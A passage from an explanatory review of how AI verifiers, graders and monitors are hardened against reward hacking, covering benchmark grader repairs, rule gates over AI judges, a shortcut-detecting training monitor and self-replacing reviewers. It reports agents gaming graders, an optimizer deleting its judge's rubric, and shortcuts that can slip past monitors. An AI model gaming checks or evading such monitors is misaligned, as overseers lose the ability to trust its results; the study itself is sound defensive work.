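The repairs lowered the honest pass rate more on SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Later rounds of repair also helped less. When attackers could read the grader's code, their success rate on Terminal-Bench fell by 19 points in the first two rounds and by only four in the last five. Attackers who can read the code still succeed more than half the time.

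Some tasks can't be repaired this way. Zhong and colleagues give the example of securely erasing a file. Inside the test container, a properly overwritten file looks the same as one that was simply deleted, so the benchmark needs a different environment.

When an auditor knows exactly what a grader misses, a narrow fix can catch it while rejecting little correct work. Abrich's count checks, which caught duplicate payment requests in AppWorld, rejected none of 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. However, 12 of the 13 made the same changes as the reference solution, so the result shows little about whether the checks would reject correct work that takes an unusual form.

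### Fixed rules that overrule the judge

Many qualities still need an AI judge, and a judge can rationalize approving bad work. Wahi, whose optimizer once deleted its judge's rubric and got a better score, proposes keeping the judge without making its approval final. In this system, one model proposes changes to a prompt. Simple code then counts the edits and examples, looks for forbidden instructions and confirms that the output format still works. If the proposal passes these checks, an AI reviewer grades it and can still reject it, but the reviewer can't override a failed check. The harness applies the approved changes, reruns the test cases and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has dropped.

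In about 50 rounds, these gates produced 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that the reviewer had approved but that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases caught these six, more than any single rule caught. The count of 13 is slightly too high because it includes the deleted rubric, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught.

The system also has a holdout policy to limit overfitting. One of Wahi's judges had already overfit. After it was tuned on 15 code directories, it exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the 15, as they seem to, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. People scored the 15 directories and a calibrated model scored the other 39, so the difference in labels may explain part of the drop.

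Under the policy, the harness splits the cases once and keeps that split. The models that propose and review changes are shown only the training cases, and the harness records a single pass rate for the held-out ones. It withholds details for the same reason that SEAL's sealed audit returned only an accept or reject. On the largest suite, with 100 cases, one optimization pass raised the training score by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi considers this good evidence of generalization. But there were only 19 held-out cases, so the 10.5-point gain represents only two more passing cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite can change the result by one case.

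Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no holdout, because a holdout that small would reveal little. Most of Wahi's ten suites are under this limit, so they lack the protection even though small suites are the easiest to overfit. For these suites, the system relies on the fixed rules and the AI reviewer, which Wahi acknowledges has the same weaknesses as any other judge. A proposer also gets up to three tries and remembers the reviewer's objections, so it may learn to please the reviewer.

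Fixed rules introduce their own errors. The written instructions allowed the proposer four edits and three examples, but the code rejected anything over two edits or one example, and this mismatch caused two of the 13 rejections. The rules also catch only the wording their author expected. However, they take almost no compute to run. In the 100-case run, proposing and reviewing a change used about 15,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while rerunning the cases used about 45 million.

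Changing the order of the judge's output helped more than rewriting its rubric. Four rewrites did not raise exact agreement above the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This takes far fewer resources than meta-verification, which trains a second model to grade the reasons, but the judge agreed exactly on only three more of the 54 directories than it did with the original prompt.

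### Verifiers that change with the agent

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed verifier can keep working as a model improves, because training pushes the model toward outputs the verifier wrongly accepts. Each kind of verifier also has a weakness. Tests take few resources and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what people want. AI judges cover more but are easier to exploit. Expert review is thorough and hard to fool but too slow for training. The Qwen Team concludes that developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier during training.

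The team's main example is a monitor that reads each trajectory for signs that the agent looked up the original fix or used another shortcut. Training penalizes the runs it flags. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examines recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The team compared models trained with and without the monitor, and counted a solution as clean if it passed the tests and the monitor didn't flag it:

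| Benchmark | Clean solutions, without → with monitor | Flagged solutions that passed, without → with monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% |

The gain in clean solutions is large, but the same monitor was used both to train the model and to judge which solutions were clean. A model that learned to take shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognize would also be counted as clean. Human review of a sample of the unflagged runs could show how much of the gain is real.

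The ordinary pass rate (the sum of the two columns) fell from 77.8% to 65.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the lost passes may have been good patches that the agent reached in a forbidden way, so again, whether the drop is acceptable depends on whether the goal is debugging skill or only a working patch.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal way to change the verifier. Its system improves agents by repeatedly editing their code and keeping the versions that score well, and it uses the same process to improve the AI reviewers that score them. During each period of the search, called an epoch, one frozen reviewer scores every agent while challengers compete on a fixed set of cases with trusted labels. At the end of the epoch, a challenger takes over only if it beats the current reviewer on those cases. After a replacement, the system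 erases every score that depended on the old reviewer.

The fixed cases limit how much worse a replacement can be. Let $Q$ be a reviewer's true score on them, and suppose each estimate of $Q$ is off by at most $\eta$. If the new reviewer has the highest estimate, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

In the worst case, the estimate is $\eta$ too high for the new reviewer and $\eta$ too low for the old one. If estimates are accurate to within three points, a replacement could be at most six points worse than the reviewer it replaces.

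On DeepSWE, the best coding agent from this search solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed verifier. The held-out set is only a fraction of the benchmark's 113 tasks, so the gap is at most eight tasks. The coding agents also had real tests to pass throughout the search, in addition to the changing reviewer.

### Drift and scores that can't be compared

A changing verifier can drift toward whatever its agents produce, and scores from different versions may not be comparable. Iacob and colleagues largely address both problems where trusted labels exist, because the labels stay the same from one epoch to the next. They acknowledge that scores are comparable across epochs only when such labels exist.

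Their agents for writing mathematical proofs and scientific papers have no such labels, so the team had outside AI judges score the finished work. The best proof writer averaged 4.33 out of 7 across three graders, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. But one of the graders came from the same search as the proof writer. Without that grader, the proof writer averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

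The paper writers did better on this test. All four AI reviewers accepted more papers from the best writer than from the fixed-verifier search, with average acceptance rates of 40.5% and 21.8%. However, the reviewers' acceptance rates for the same papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so the average indicates progress but doesn't show how good the papers are.

Fixed labels also shift the overfitting risk onto the labels themselves, because the search uses the same labeled cases at every replacement. Repeated use of a hidden check inflates the winner's score, so Iacob and colleagues keep a separate test set that the search never sees. Similarly, developers of a monitor like the Qwen Team's would have to score an early model and a later one with the same version of the monitor to compare them, which is possible if they have saved the trajectories.

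### When rejecting correct work is the cheaper error

Iacob and colleagues also made a paper reviewer stricter by rewarding it for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The new reviewer treated AI and human papers about equally, but was less accurate overall than the more lenient reviewer from the fixed search. On a set where people had accepted half the papers, it was right 80% of the time and accepted 32%. Those figures imply that it passed only about 2% of the papers people had rejected, and turned down about 38% of those they had accepted.

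Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the costs of the two errors and on how much of the work is correct. Suppose a share $p$ of outputs is correct, and a stricter verifier lowers the false positive rate by $\Delta f$ and raises the false negative rate by $\Delta r$. If an accepted wrong output costs $W$ and a rejected correct one costs $R$, the stricter verifier is better when

$$(1-p)\,\Delta f\,W > p\,\Delta r\,R$$

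On Terminal-Bench, the repairs without safeguards stopped 5.6 more attacks per hundred with the code visible than the safeguarded repairs did, but they also failed 20 more honest attempts per hundred. If attacks and honest attempts were equally common, the stricter grader, the one repaired without safeguards, would be better only if a successful attack did more than roughly 3.6 times as much harm as failing an honest attempt. If honest attempts outnumbered attacks nine to one, the attack would have to do more than roughly 32 times as much harm.

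A false rejection matters less when the agent can try again. In the earlier example, an agent is right 20% of the time, and its verifier passes 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. The agent needs about four attempts to get one accepted, and 69% of accepted work is correct. A stricter verifier that passes 60% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones raises the correct share to 88%, but the agent then needs about seven attempts. The extra attempts are usually worthwhile for a payment or a software release, where a mistake is expensive and another attempt costs little. They are less worthwhile if every rejection takes an hour of an expert's time.

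When a verifier provides the training reward, strictness is also safer than generosity, up to a point. In the access-policy experiments, generous verifiers did more damage than strict ones. But a verifier that rejects nearly everything leaves the model with nothing to learn from, and one that consistently rejects correct answers can change the model's behavior. One model learned to answer in Chinese because of such rejections.

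False acceptances and false rejections can both distort a benchmark's results. False rejections favor models that have memorized the expected solution, as the overly strict SWE-bench tests did. Maintainers who tighten a grader therefore need to publish how many correct but unusual solutions it now rejects.
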